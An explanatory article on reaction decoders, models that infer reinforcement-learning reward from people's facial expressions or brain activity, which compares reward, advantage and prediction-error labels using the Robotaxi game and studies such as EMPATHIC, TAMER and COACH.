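# Decoders that turn human reactions into reward, and their transfer between tasks

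## What a reaction decoder does

A reaction decoder is a model that estimates how well a machine is doing from a person's reactions to it, such as a frown, a nod or a change in brain activity. The aim is to let a robot or program learn from reactions that people produce anyway, so nobody has to stop and press a button or write a scoring rule. Most of the research belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score.

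Suppose a person watching a simulated taxi on a screen frowns when it drives into a parked car. If the taxi's software already receives a score for the crash, the frown adds little. Without a score, the software has to infer which events are good and which are bad from video of the person's face and a log of the taxi's moves. The frown is some evidence that crashing is bad, but not very strong evidence, because the person might be frowning at a strange turn the taxi made two seconds ago, bracing for the next collision, or thinking about something unrelated.

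The taxi comes from Robotaxi, a simple grid game that Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. EMPATHIC is their general method for building and using reaction decoders, which they call reaction mappings.

### Reward, policy and return

An *agent* is whatever acts, here the taxi's software. At each time step the agent is in some *state* (where the taxi, the passengers and the obstacles are), chooses an *action* (straight on, left or right) and arrives in a new state. The *reward* is a number attached to that step. Robotaxi gives +6 for picking up a passenger, −1 for hitting a roadblock, −5 for hitting a parked car and 0 for everything else. A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

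A good agent looks past the next reward to the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a passenger three steps away contributes $6 \times 0.95^3$, or about 5.1. A *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of such a task, consists of the states $S$, the actions $A$, the probabilities $T$ of moving from state to state, the reward function $R$, the discount factor $\gamma$ and the distribution $d_0$ of starting states.

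All of this assumes somebody has written down $R$. That takes a minute for a grid game, but it may be hopeless for a household robot that should put things away where its new owners like them. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) notes that in many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem. The usual remedy is to get the missing information from people.

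### Feedback people mean to give, and reactions they don't

Metz and colleagues repeat a common distinction between explicit and implicit feedback. Human observers give explicit feedback consciously, and a reward model can use it directly. Implicit feedback is information that people communicate but that needs further processing, such as a facial expression or a remark addressed to nobody. Cui and colleagues emphasize intention instead. They define implicit feedback as the evaluative signals that people give naturally, without intending to communicate explicitly.

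The two definitions classify a smile put on for the robot's benefit differently, because the smile needs processing but the person is teaching. Intention looks like the better test here, since someone who has to remember to smile is making an effort, and the smile may well look different from a spontaneous one. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, found that people who believed their faces were helping to train a game character moved their mouths more than people who did not believe this.

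Explicit feedback is clearer, and Cui and colleagues expect implicit feedback to carry less information in a given time and to be harder to interpret. But implicit feedback takes no extra effort from the person, which matters because people tire of teaching. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, where sessions lasted at most 15 minutes, the rate of button presses rose at first and then fell sharply.

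### The formal problem

Cui and colleagues name their problem *learning from implicit human feedback* and define it by altering the Markov decision process:

$$\langle S, A, T, R^{\mathcal{H}}, X^{\mathcal{H}}, \Xi, d_0, \gamma \rangle$$

The written reward function $R$ has gone. In its place stands $R^{\mathcal{H}}$, the reward function of the *observer* $\mathcal{H}$, the person who watches the agent. The agent has no access to $R^{\mathcal{H}}$. It receives observations $x$ from the set $X^{\mathcal{H}}$ instead, for example a stretch of video of the observer's face, and these arrive on their own schedule, out of step with the agent's actions. The remaining new symbol, $\Xi$, is an observation function. It gives the probability of each observation, given the agent's trajectory (the sequence of states and actions so far) and the observer's reward function:

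$$\Xi(x \mid \text{trajectory}, R^{\mathcal{H}})$$

The agent's goal is to maximise return under $R^{\mathcal{H}}$, a function it can never look up.

In this formulation, a reaction is evidence about a reward function, not a reward itself. $\Xi$ maps the observer's preferences to their facial reactions, and the agent must infer in the opposite direction. If an observer would make the same faces under two different reward functions, no decoder can tell which one the observer holds, however much video it has. In the extreme case, an observer whose expression never changes reveals nothing about their reward function.

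The problem has the structure of a partially observable decision process, in which the agent cannot fully observe the state, and here the unobserved part is the reward function. Cui and colleagues assume that $R^{\mathcal{H}}$ stays constant, but they include it in the observer's internal state, which changes over time and also contains the observer's beliefs about the task and the agent's policy. For example, an observer may stop frowning at crashes after the tenth while disliking them as much as before. The state in their formulation includes the state of the game and anything else in the room or the person that affects the reaction.

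### Two stages

Nobody knows how to write down $\Xi$ for human facial reactions. EMPATHIC instead uses recorded examples to learn the reverse mapping, from reactions to facts about the task.

In the first stage, an observer watches an agent perform a *training task* whose reward function $R$ the researchers know. The researchers give the observer a reason to want the agent to succeed; Cui and colleagues paid people in proportion to what the agent earned. They film the observer and use $R$ to compute a *task statistic* for each time step. A task statistic is any number that researchers can calculate from the task, and reward is the simplest. They then use supervised learning to train the decoder to predict these statistics from the film.

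In the second stage, an observer watches an agent attempt a *deployment task*, where the environment gives little or no reward. The decoder estimates the missing statistic from the observer's reactions. The agent can use these estimates to change its policy directly, to decide what to explore, or to infer $R^{\mathcal{H}}$ and plan accordingly.

The payment is easy to overlook, but the first stage depends on it. The labels come from $R$, while the faces come from $R^{\mathcal{H}}$. If an observer enjoys watching the taxi crash, the data will pair delighted faces with a label of −5, and the decoder will learn that delight is a bad sign. (Later researchers have also tried to train decoders without any task of known reward.)

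The framework leaves several choices open, including which reactions to record, which statistic to predict and whose reactions to train on. The same person or task may appear in both stages. Cui and colleagues conjecture that a single decoder for everyone will be generally useful, and that decoders fitted to particular people or tasks will do better.

### Why the task stays out of the input

The decoder takes only the observer's reactions as input. Cui and colleagues leave out the state and the action so that a decoder trained on one task can run on another. The coordinates of a parked car have no counterpart in a task where a robot arm sorts rubbish, but an observer's face can be visible in both tasks.

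Another reason is that the state determines the reward in the training task. For example, the label is always −5 when the taxi drives onto a parked car. A model with access to the state could therefore predict every label without using the face, and it would be useless once the task changed.

Using a decoder on a new task assumes that people react to good events in a similar way whatever the task. More exactly, the probability that an event was good, given a certain reaction, has to stay roughly the same between training and deployment. That probability depends on how common good events are as well as on how people react. Suppose observers frown after 60% of bad events and 20% of good ones. If half of the events in a task are bad, a frown indicates a bad event with probability 0.75. If only one event in ten is bad, that probability drops to 0.25, even though people frown in exactly the same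 way.

People may not all frown in the same way. Cui and colleagues themselves cite cognitive science research that treats facial expressions as tools for managing social situations, so their interpretation can vary with the context and the person. The decoder's input also leaves out the state, which any human interpreter would use, so the decoder can't distinguish a smile right after a crash from a smile right after a pickup.

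### From buttons to faces

Much of this work descends from *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), which proposed that a person could train an agent simply by signalling approval and disapproval. Trainers in its Tetris experiments used a keyboard rather than their faces, and were told to press "p" for positive feedback and "n" for negative, more than once for emphasis. The agent fits a function $\hat{H}(s,a)$, which predicts how strongly the trainer will approve of action $a$ in state $s$, and then takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up future approval. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that it doesn't need to, because an attentive trainer already considers the long-term effects of a move when judging it. By its third game the Tetris agent was clearing more than 50 lines on average, which the 2008 paper describes as an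 order of magnitude faster than the best agents that learned alone.

A reaction decoder takes a human signal as input and outputs something about the task. This is roughly the reverse of TAMER's $\hat{H}$, which predicts the human signal from the task's state and action. A TAMER agent can therefore continue after the trainer leaves, but its model is tied to one task. A decoder might work on a new task, but it needs a person there to watch. Both have to account for the delay between an event and the person's response, which TAMER does with a probability distribution over delays. Instructions about timing can also help when people give feedback by pressing buttons, but they would be of little use to someone who frowns without noticing. Knox and Stone, for example, warned some of their trainers not to give feedback for an action they anticipated but which had not yet occurred.

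In 2007, before TAMER, Joost Broekens added facial expressions to a robot's reward, with a fixed number for each kind of expression. According to Li and colleagues, the user wore nine stickers on their face to help the software recognise the expressions.

In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) had an agent learn what a user's expressions meant. The agent chose grips for a simulated grasping task, and the user could press a button to give it a reward of −5 whenever it misbehaved. Its input was the position of 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth, with no information about the object or the current grip, and from these points it learned to predict future reward. It learned to keep switching grips until the user's expression showed approval. When every episode brought a new object, this agent needed about 137 button presses over 15 episodes, compared with 624 for an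 agent that received the identities of the object and grip instead of the face. The comparison somewhat favors the agent that used the face, since the identity of an object that never reappears is useless for learning. The experiment also had only one user, who was well trained and had been told to be as expressive as possible. EMPATHIC later built on the paper's idea of a value function "independent of the features of a task" that could serve in several tasks.

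In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) returned to fixing the meaning of each reaction in advance. While a small robot car explored a maze, a ready-made classifier sorted the user's expression into one of eight categories. "Happy" counted as +1, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness counted as −1. The classifier got the sign wrong about 15% of the time. Arakawa and colleagues report that the car learned well anyway, though I would not rely much on this result.

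The method also uses the maze's own reward, and the weight on human feedback shrinks at every step, so misread faces could slow the car down but should not mislead it permanently. The paper's measured results come from simulated observers, which gave +1 whenever the agent moved closer to its goal. According to the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), such a rule may not represent people well, because real feedback tends to be positive, depends on the agent's current policy and drifts over time.

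In the largest facial study, by Li and colleagues, 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum used a keyboard to train a Mario character through TAMER. In two of the four conditions, the experimenters told participants that their facial expressions would also count, although the agent learned only from the key presses. Li and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict whether each key press was positive or negative from the two seconds of video around it, and tested it on people whose videos it had not trained on. Accuracy was 66% with neither the facial instruction nor competition, 70% with the instruction alone, 73% when people only competed against family or friends on a leaderboard, and 78% with both. Guessing gives about 50%. Competition helped at least as much as instruction, which suggests that facial expressions carry usable information even when people aren't asked to make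 them.

Using that information to train the agent was harder. Li and colleagues replayed the recorded sessions with the predicted signs in place of the key presses. The agent did much better than it did with random feedback only in the 78% condition, where it reached a game score of around 10, compared with around 20 with the true signs. The network also needed key presses as labels, so the method still required explicit teaching.

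Other research uses brain activity instead of facial expressions. An *error-related potential* is a brain response that follows a perceived error and can be recorded with electrodes on the scalp. This method works even when observers aren't expressive, but they have to wear the electrodes. The signal is also narrower than facial expressions because it marks errors and does not by itself distinguish a success from an uneventful moment.

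Unlike the earlier facial systems, EMPATHIC took its labels from the task's own reward, not from key presses or a table of expressions. Its instructions were also different. Cui and colleagues told observers only that their reactions were being recorded for research. As far as they knew, EMPATHIC was the first system that tried to learn from people who hadn't been explicitly told to teach or react. Half of the museum visitors hadn't been told what to do with their faces either, but all of them were teaching through key presses.

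Labels from the task also let Cui and colleagues check which expressions accompany good and bad events. In their videos, nods tended to accompany good events and frowns bad ones, but smiles, a large share of all the gestures, were not closely associated with either. A rule that scored every smile as +1 would have given the taxi a reward signal close to noise. The evidence is modest because only 17 observers, most of them computer science students, watched a single game, and two of the researchers labeled the gestures without measuring how well they agreed. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be specific to their setting, though it fits earlier psychological research showing that smiles can mean many things.

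## Choosing what to decode: reward, advantage, surprise or prediction error

A decoder learns to predict the number researchers assign to each clip of a person's reaction. EMPATHIC uses the reward of the event as that number, but people may not be reacting to reward. In Robotaxi, the taxi earns +6 for every passenger, and an observer might cheer the first and ignore the fifth in a row. If reactions depend on what the observer expected, or on how well the agent usually does, reward is only a rough label for them, and the mismatch grows as the agent's skill changes.

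### The candidates and their formulas

Most of the candidates use two functions. The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the return an agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows its policy $\pi$. The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

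A star in place of $\pi$ means that the agent follows the best possible policy.

*Reward*, $R(s,a,s')$, concerns a single step. A turn towards a distant passenger earns 0, however clever it is.

*Optimality* is 1 if no other action has a higher $Q^*$ in that state, and 0 otherwise. The clever turn scores 1, but a slightly wasteful detour and a head-on crash both score 0.

*Advantage* is how much better an action is than what the policy achieves on average from the same state:

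$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Researchers can also compute the advantage for the best policy, as $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. It is 0 for a best action and negative for any other, so an observer who reacted to $A^*$ would never be pleased, even by a best action.

*Prediction error* is the outcome minus what the observer expected. For a single event it is simply $\delta = r - E$, where $E$ is the expected reward. In a longer task, reinforcement learning uses the *temporal difference error*, which also counts changes in the outlook:

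$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

When a taxi turns towards a passenger, the temporal difference error is positive at the turn, before any reward arrives. If $V$ is the true value of the agent's policy, the temporal difference error for an action equals its advantage on average. The two differ when the observer is wrong about the agent, or by chance. If a passenger happens to appear right in front of a badly driven taxi, the error is positive for a reason unrelated to the quality of the last turn.

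*Surprise* is how unexpected an outcome is, whether good or bad. The simplest measure is the absolute value of the prediction error, $|\delta|$.

Cui and colleagues instead define "surprise" as $Q^{\pi^b}(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)$, where $\pi^b$ is the policy the agent follows. Its magnitude is the return the agent loses after the action by following $\pi^b$ instead of the optimal policy. The difference is never positive and does not include the observer's expectation.

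### One fork in the road

Suppose the taxi comes to a fork with a passenger on one side and a parked car on the other, and nothing after the fork matters. An observer who thinks the two are equally likely expects a reward of $0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times (-5) = 0.5$. If the taxi then chooses the passenger, the prediction error is +5.5. Later the taxi improves and chooses the passenger 95% of the time. The observer now expects $0.95 \times 6 + 0.05 \times (-5) = 5.45$, so the same choice gives a prediction error of +0.55.

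At another fork, the taxi must hit either a roadblock (−1) or a parked car (−5). It has always hit the car so far, so the observer expects −5. This time it hits the roadblock, which gives a prediction error of +4.

| Event | Expected | Reward | Prediction error | Surprise | $A^*$ | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger, taxi right 50% of the time | 0.5 | +6 | +5.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 1 |
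| Parked car, same taxi | 0.5 | −5 | −5.5 | 5.5 | −11 | 0 |
| Passenger, taxi right 95% of the time | 5.45 | +6 | +0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 1 |
| Parked car, same taxi | 5.45 | −5 | −10.45 | 10.45 | −11 | 0 |
| Roadblock, taxi had always hit the car | −5 | −1 | +4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The table has no column for the advantage $A^\pi$ because $A^\pi$ equals the prediction error here, as long as the observer knows the taxi's odds. It also has no column for EMPATHIC's "surprise", which would be 0 in every row, even for the unexpected crash, because nothing follows the fork.

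Reward, $A^*$ and optimality depend only on the task and the action, while prediction error, $A^\pi$ and surprise also depend on the agent's record. In the last row, reward and prediction error have opposite signs, so a decoder that decodes the observer's relief as positive reward would reward the taxi for hitting roadblocks.

### Training on a poor agent, deploying on an improving one

A decoder could be trained on people watching the taxi that is right half the time. They are pleased when it picks up a passenger (labelled +6) and displeased when it crashes (labelled −5). We couldn't tell from these data whether their faces follow reward or prediction error, because the two always differ by 0.5, the expected reward.

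When an observer has watched an agent learn until it is right 95% of the time, picking up a passenger produces a tenth of the prediction error it used to. If facial reactions follow prediction error, the observer will barely react to a pickup, and the decoder's output will drift towards what it gives for an uneventful moment. A rare crash will still produce a strong reaction, because its prediction error is nearly twice as large as any in the training data. The decoder would therefore keep detecting mistakes long after it had stopped detecting successes.

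Comparisons between agents can go further wrong. A hopeless taxi that hits a roadblock instead of a car produces a prediction error of +4, while an excellent taxi that picks up a passenger produces only +0.55, so a decoder that treated these errors as rewards would rank the roadblock higher. Averaging over many events doesn't help, because the average prediction error is $0.5 \times 5.5 - 0.5 \times 5.5 = 0$ for the mediocre taxi and $0.95 \times 0.55 - 0.05 \times 10.45 = 0$ for the excellent one. Advantage also averages to zero for any policy, because it measures each action against that policy's own average. Once observers know what to expect from an agent, their average reaction carries no information about how good it is.

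How much this matters depends on what the agent does with the decoder's output. An agent that treats the output as reward may abandon its best action, because that action appears to lose value as the agent improves. If the agent treats the output as advantage, the fading signal means only that there is nothing left to change. In principle, an agent could also recover the reward by adding the expectation back, since $0.55 + 5.45 = 6$. But it would have to estimate what the observer expects, and any error in that estimate would carry over into the reward. Cui and colleagues suggest modeling such hidden states of the observer explicitly. EMPATHIC does not do this, and they list changing expectations among the likely influences on reactions that it leaves out.

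In Cui and colleagues' training task, reward and prediction error are hard to tell apart. After each pickup, the Robotaxi agent chooses at random, with equal probability, whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, and it never gets better at the task. An observer who had worked this out would expect $(6 - 1 - 5)/3 = 0$ from the next pickup, so prediction error would equal reward at the moment of choice. The two could differ at the moment of impact, because by then the observer can usually see where the taxi is going. The agent also has a 10% chance of choosing again at every step. Cui and colleagues added this partly because they thought that violating people's expectations would produce more reactions, so they were relying on prediction error to some extent even though the labels were rewards.

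### Trainers who change their minds

The best evidence that people judge an agent against its own record comes from people who were deliberately teaching. For *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs took a detour around them, and good dogs took the shortest route that avoided them. After every step, participants moved a slider from −50 to 50, whose labels included praise, treats, scolding and a mild electric shock.

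In the first two rounds, the dog behaved as the participant had been led to expect. In the third round, every dog took the alright route, so all participants judged the same first step from the same square. They rated that step +9.8 on average if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The ratings for bad dogs differed from those for each of the other groups by a statistically significant amount.

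Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as a session goes on, which could mean that they adjust to the learner or that they get tired. Tiredness does not explain these results, because all participants gave the rating at the same point in the session, yet some praised what others punished.

The ratings don't match the advantage exactly, though. Repeating its usual route gives a dog an advantage of 0, yet participants punished the alright dogs for doing so. Based on advantage, the step should also have been rated worst when a good dog took it, but the good dog's mean rating was slightly, though not significantly, better than the alright dog's. Perhaps participants compared the step with the best route as well as with the dog's past behavior, or perhaps they were losing patience with a dog that didn't improve.

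MacGlashan and colleagues argue that advantage is still a good model of feedback because it reproduces how sensible trainers behave. Such trainers praise a good action less as the learner adopts it. Advantage behaves the same way, because as the probability of an action approaches 1, $V^\pi(s)$ approaches $Q^\pi(s,a)$ and the advantage approaches 0. Sensible trainers also praise a mediocre action while it improves on the learner's usual behavior, and punish it once the learner usually does better. For example, hitting a roadblock has an advantage of $-1 - (-5) = +4$ for a taxi that nearly always hits parked cars, but $-1 - 6 = -7$ for one that nearly always finds passengers.

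Their algorithm, COACH (*Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans*), puts the trainer's feedback $f$ where the advantage would normally go in the update of the policy:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, f \, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy and $\alpha$ is the step size. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. If $f$ equals $Q^\pi$ or $A^\pi$, the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning one that no small change would improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) analyses a later version of the algorithm for reward, policy and advantage feedback. So a designer may not need to know exactly which quantity people supply. But the proof for advantage assumes that the feedback equals the advantage for every state and action, which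 is hard to achieve with a slider and harder with facial expressions.

Feedback that depends on the agent's policy is also hard for a trainer to give. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that a trainer cannot see the policy directly and in practice can only estimate it by watching the agent. The feedback a trainer can give is therefore closer to a prediction error, measured against what the trainer expects the agent to do.

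They also show how treating such feedback as a fixed score can fail. Using TAMER, they trained a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove off. One reward was less than the earlier burst, so it *lowered* TAMER's estimate for staying still until driving forward had the higher estimate. A taxi whose passengers bring +5.5 at first and +0.55 later could go wrong in the same way. With COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to stay still.

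The robot's only trainer was a co-author with a game controller, so the demonstration shows how the failure works but not how often it would occur. The dog experiment is a limited guide to decoding reactions because its participants were teaching the agent as well as watching it, and a teacher may withhold praise as a deliberate strategy. An observer's smile is unlikely to fade for that reason and may fade for others, such as boredom.

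### Brain responses to one's own outcomes

One theory in neuroscience suggests why involuntary reactions might fade. When people make a mistake in a task that requires quick responses, an electrode over the front and middle of the scalp picks up a negative voltage that peaks about 80 milliseconds after the response begins. A similar negative voltage follows when people are told that they were wrong. In one experiment, it appeared when participants tried to press a button after one second and then received feedback that their estimate was off. Holroyd and Coles (2002), in *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing*, proposed that both voltages arise when the brain first detects that things are going worse than expected. In their account, neurons that release dopamine carry this prediction error to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, which uses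 it to improve performance.

The account draws on recordings from monkeys. Before a monkey has learned a task, its dopamine neurons fire when the reward arrives. After learning, they fire at the light that signals the start of the trial and no longer respond to the reward. If the expected reward doesn't come, their firing drops when it was due. If an observer's brain worked this way while watching a taxi, it would respond to the turn that made the pickup likely and barely respond to the pickup.

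The *feedback-related negativity* is a signal that appears roughly 200 to 350 milliseconds after feedback. According to the review *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, it follows positive and neutral feedback as well as negative. A decoder therefore has to measure the signal's size, because its presence alone is weak evidence that the feedback was negative.

Researchers have long disputed whether the size of the brain response encodes a signed prediction error. *A neural reward prediction error revealed by a meta-analysis of ERPs* (Sambrook and Goslin, 2015) sets out how to tell. Suppose people win or lose either a small or a large sum, with an expected value of 0. If the response encodes signed prediction error, a larger win should push the voltage further in one direction and a larger loss should push it further in the other. If it encodes surprise, larger sums should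 push the voltage the same way whether people win or lose. If it only separates good from bad, it should not depend on the sum. A response that encodes signed prediction error should also depend on how likely the outcome was, since an improbable win produces a larger error than a probable win of the same size.

The published results were inconsistent. Of the experiments that varied the size of the outcome, six found the effect that Holroyd and Coles predicted, eight found none, and three found the opposite. Of those that varied its likelihood, thirteen found the predicted effect and six found none. The results differed partly because researchers had measured the response in different ways, sometimes in time windows that didn't overlap.

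Sambrook and Goslin therefore ignored the published effect sizes and instead traced the voltage curves printed in the papers, then averaged them across experiments. The averaged curves showed strong effects of both size and likelihood on the feedback-related negativity, as a signed prediction error requires. They also showed strong effects of size and likelihood regardless of sign, across much of the recording. So the same electrodes seem to pick up both prediction error and surprise, and a decoder given the whole signal could learn either one, depending on its labels. Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues (2012), in *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error*, applied formal criteria for a prediction error to magnetic recordings of people gambling and reached a compatible result.

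Most of these experiments used money or points, and the results are less clear when outcomes are unpleasant. Huang and Yu (2014), in *The feedback-related negativity reflects “more or less” prediction error*, compared people who missed a win with people who escaped a loss. Escaping a loss is better than expected, so on Holroyd and Coles's theory it should make the voltage less negative. Instead, it made the voltage more negative, just as missing a win did. Huang and Yu conclude that the response may reflect whether an outcome is more or less than expected, regardless of whether more is better. This would be a serious ambiguity for a decoder, because a taxi that narrowly avoids a parked car and one that just fails to pick up a passenger would produce similar signals.

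Gu, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors*, argue for surprise. They set the dopamine theory against the *PRO model* (prediction of response and outcome), in which the same part of the brain responds to any violation of expectation, good or bad. Their experiment used both monetary rewards and painful electric shocks, and they interpret the activity as unsigned. Stewardson and Sambrook (2021), in *Reward prediction error in the ERP following unconditioned aversive stimuli*, note that very few studies have measured the feedback-related negativity with outcomes that are unpleasant in themselves, such as shocks, rather than messages about lost points. The evidence for signed prediction error is therefore better for gains and losses of money, which include Robotaxi's fines, than for outcomes in general.

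In all of these tasks, the person whose EEG was recorded also received the outcome, and had usually chosen or acted to get it, which probably affected their response. *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning* reports that the feedback-related negativity follows a prediction error based on what people predict *after* acting, when they may already sense that they have made a mistake. Someone watching a robot arm can only base their prediction on what they see, so the same slip may surprise them more than it would surprise the person who made it.

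### Mood follows expectation, but only partly

Faces may have more to do with how people feel than with any single brain response. In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) had 26 people choose repeatedly between a guaranteed sum and a gamble, and asked them every two or three trials how happy they were at that moment. Over 150 trials, participants' money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51, but their happiness did not rise. It averaged 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that was not significant.

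What did predict happiness was a weighted sum of recent events:

$$\text{Happiness}(t) = w_0 + w_1 \sum_{j=1}^{t} \gamma^{t-j} CR_j + w_2 \sum_{j=1}^{t} \gamma^{t-j} EV_j + w_3 \sum_{j=1}^{t} \gamma^{t-j} RPE_j$$

$CR$ is a guaranteed sum that the person chose, $EV$ is the expected value of a chosen gamble, and $RPE$ is the gamble's reward minus $EV$. Here $\gamma$ is a rate of forgetting, unrelated to the discount factor. It averaged 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago had about 8% of the effect of a pound won just now. On average, the formula explained a little under half of the variation in each person's ratings.

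All three weights were positive, and $w_2$ was smaller than $w_3$. To see what this means, take a gamble that pays $R$. Its total contribution at that trial is

$$w_2 EV + w_3 (R - EV) = w_3 R - (w_3 - w_2) EV$$

Happiness would follow prediction error alone if $w_2$ were 0, and reward if $w_2$ equaled $w_3$, because the expectation would then cancel out. The measured $w_2$ lies between 0 and $w_3$. If $w_2$ is half of $w_3$, the passenger in the taxi example contributes $5.75\,w_3$ to happiness when the observer expects 0.5, and about $3.3\,w_3$ when the observer expects 5.45. The contribution falls by less than half, while the prediction error falls by 90%. However, the happiness that comes from a good prospect begins before the outcome is known, so a decoder that uses only the seconds after a pickup might miss it.

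Rutledge and colleagues ran a stricter test with 21 people, who learned the outcomes of only some of their gambles. The researchers entered the reward and the expectation at the moment of outcome as separate terms. Happiness rose with the reward and fell with the expectation, as it should if people respond to the difference between them. But the model with prediction error explained a median of 43% of the variation, only slightly more than the 39% explained by a model that used the gamble's reward. The signs of the weights have held up well, and were the same in a smartphone version with 18,420 players. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one preregistered repeat of the study, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* by Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021), and classes it as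 successful.

Later work by one of the original researchers complicates the interpretation. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), 75 people chose between two cars for points, and the size of a prize was unrelated to the chance of winning it. Happiness followed the *probability* prediction error, which is the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the expected chance of winning, rather than the reward prediction error. If someone expects an 80% chance of winning and wins, the probability prediction error is 0.2 whether the prize is large or small. In the 2014 experiments, winning against the odds was harder to separate from winning more than expected.

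Surprise may also have its own effect on how people feel. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* contrasts the gambling results with studies of perception, which involve no reward and in which people tend to feel better when they predict correctly. An observer could therefore frown at a harmless turn because it made no sense to them.

These people were also winning and losing for themselves. EMPATHIC's observers were in a more similar position than unpaid observers would be, because every event affected their pay. The closest evidence for an observer with nothing at stake is probably *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues, 2016), which found that people's happiness depended partly on the rewards a partner received. But the partner was another person, and unequal outcomes reduced happiness whether the participant received more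 or less than the partner. It isn't clear that people would feel this way about a taxi on a screen.

### What observers' faces have yielded so far

Cui and colleagues trained networks to predict six statistics other than reward from the Robotaxi videos of people watching an agent: $Q^*$, $Q^{\pi^b}$, optimality, $A^*$, $A^{\pi^b}$ and their version of surprise. Every network overfitted. As soon as its error on the training data began to fall, its error on new data began to rise. None of the networks did better on new data than a model that ignores the face and always predicts the average label.

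This is weak evidence that faces reveal only reward. The six statistics need a label at every time step, whereas the reward decoder used only steps where the taxi hit or picked up something. Cui and colleagues suspect that the main problem was time-aliasing, in which neighboring steps have nearly the same video but different labels. The labels were also approximate, because to compute the best policy they assumed that objects never disappear or reappear and that the 200-step episodes never end. There were also only 17 observers, with three episodes each.

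When Cui and colleagues trained a large network to predict reward from raw video, it did no better than guessing from how common each kind of event was. A smaller network, which received measurements of facial muscles and head movement from existing software, ranked the rewards better than chance. Both networks were given the same faces, so the large network's failure came from the method or the amount of data. The poor results for advantage could have the same explanation. None of the six statistics included what the observer expected, so the experiment did not test prediction error in the sense that matters to psychologists.

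The hand-labeled gestures are more informative about what faces can convey. Nods went with good events and frowns with bad ones, but smiles went with neither. Cui and colleagues say the result for smiles contradicts several earlier systems that treated a smile as approval. The criticism fits DQN-TAMER better than it fits *Face valuing*, which gave no expression a fixed meaning. A smile at a crash might express amusement or frustration. It might also be a sign of surprise, but we can't tell from the data because nobody asked the observers what they had expected.

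Gestures around roadblock events (−1) and parked-car events (−5) followed very similar patterns, although the second penalty was five times as large. The sign of an event's reward was therefore easier to read from a face than its size. A separate test by Cui and colleagues supports this. They gave their system various initial beliefs about how the three kinds of event rank, then checked whether decoded reactions would lead it to the correct ranking. Of the six starting beliefs, the system had the most trouble recovering from a strong belief that ranked passengers correctly but swapped the two penalties.

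One reason for caution is that the two researchers who labeled the videos marked when each gesture began and ended, not how strong it was. A parked car might produce a deeper frown that the labels don't capture. If the similarity is real, however, it is a problem for prediction error as much as for reward. An observer who expects 0 from the taxi's random choices should find the car four points worse than the roadblock on either measure. The result would fit better with something like the probability prediction error of Blain and Rutledge, where only the unexpected failure counts and its cost doesn't. (Researchers have since tried training decoders of fNIRS, a way of measuring blood oxygen in the brain with light, on graded labels.)

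An agent can learn from the sign of feedback alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) presents a version of COACH for neural networks in which feedback is always −1, 0 or 1 and only sets the direction in which the agent adjusts its policy. A decoder that classified reactions as good or bad, without estimating their strength, could in principle supply this feedback. However, its training labels would have to be based on the sign of the advantage. If they were based on the sign of the reward, the observer's relief at seeing the taxi hit a roadblock instead of a parked car would be labelled negative.

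## Collecting reactions on a task with known reward

Whichever statistic researchers decode, an observer's reactions match the labels for that statistic only if the observer wants what the reward function rewards. Researchers design much of a training task to try to give the observer that goal.

### When labels and reactions disagree

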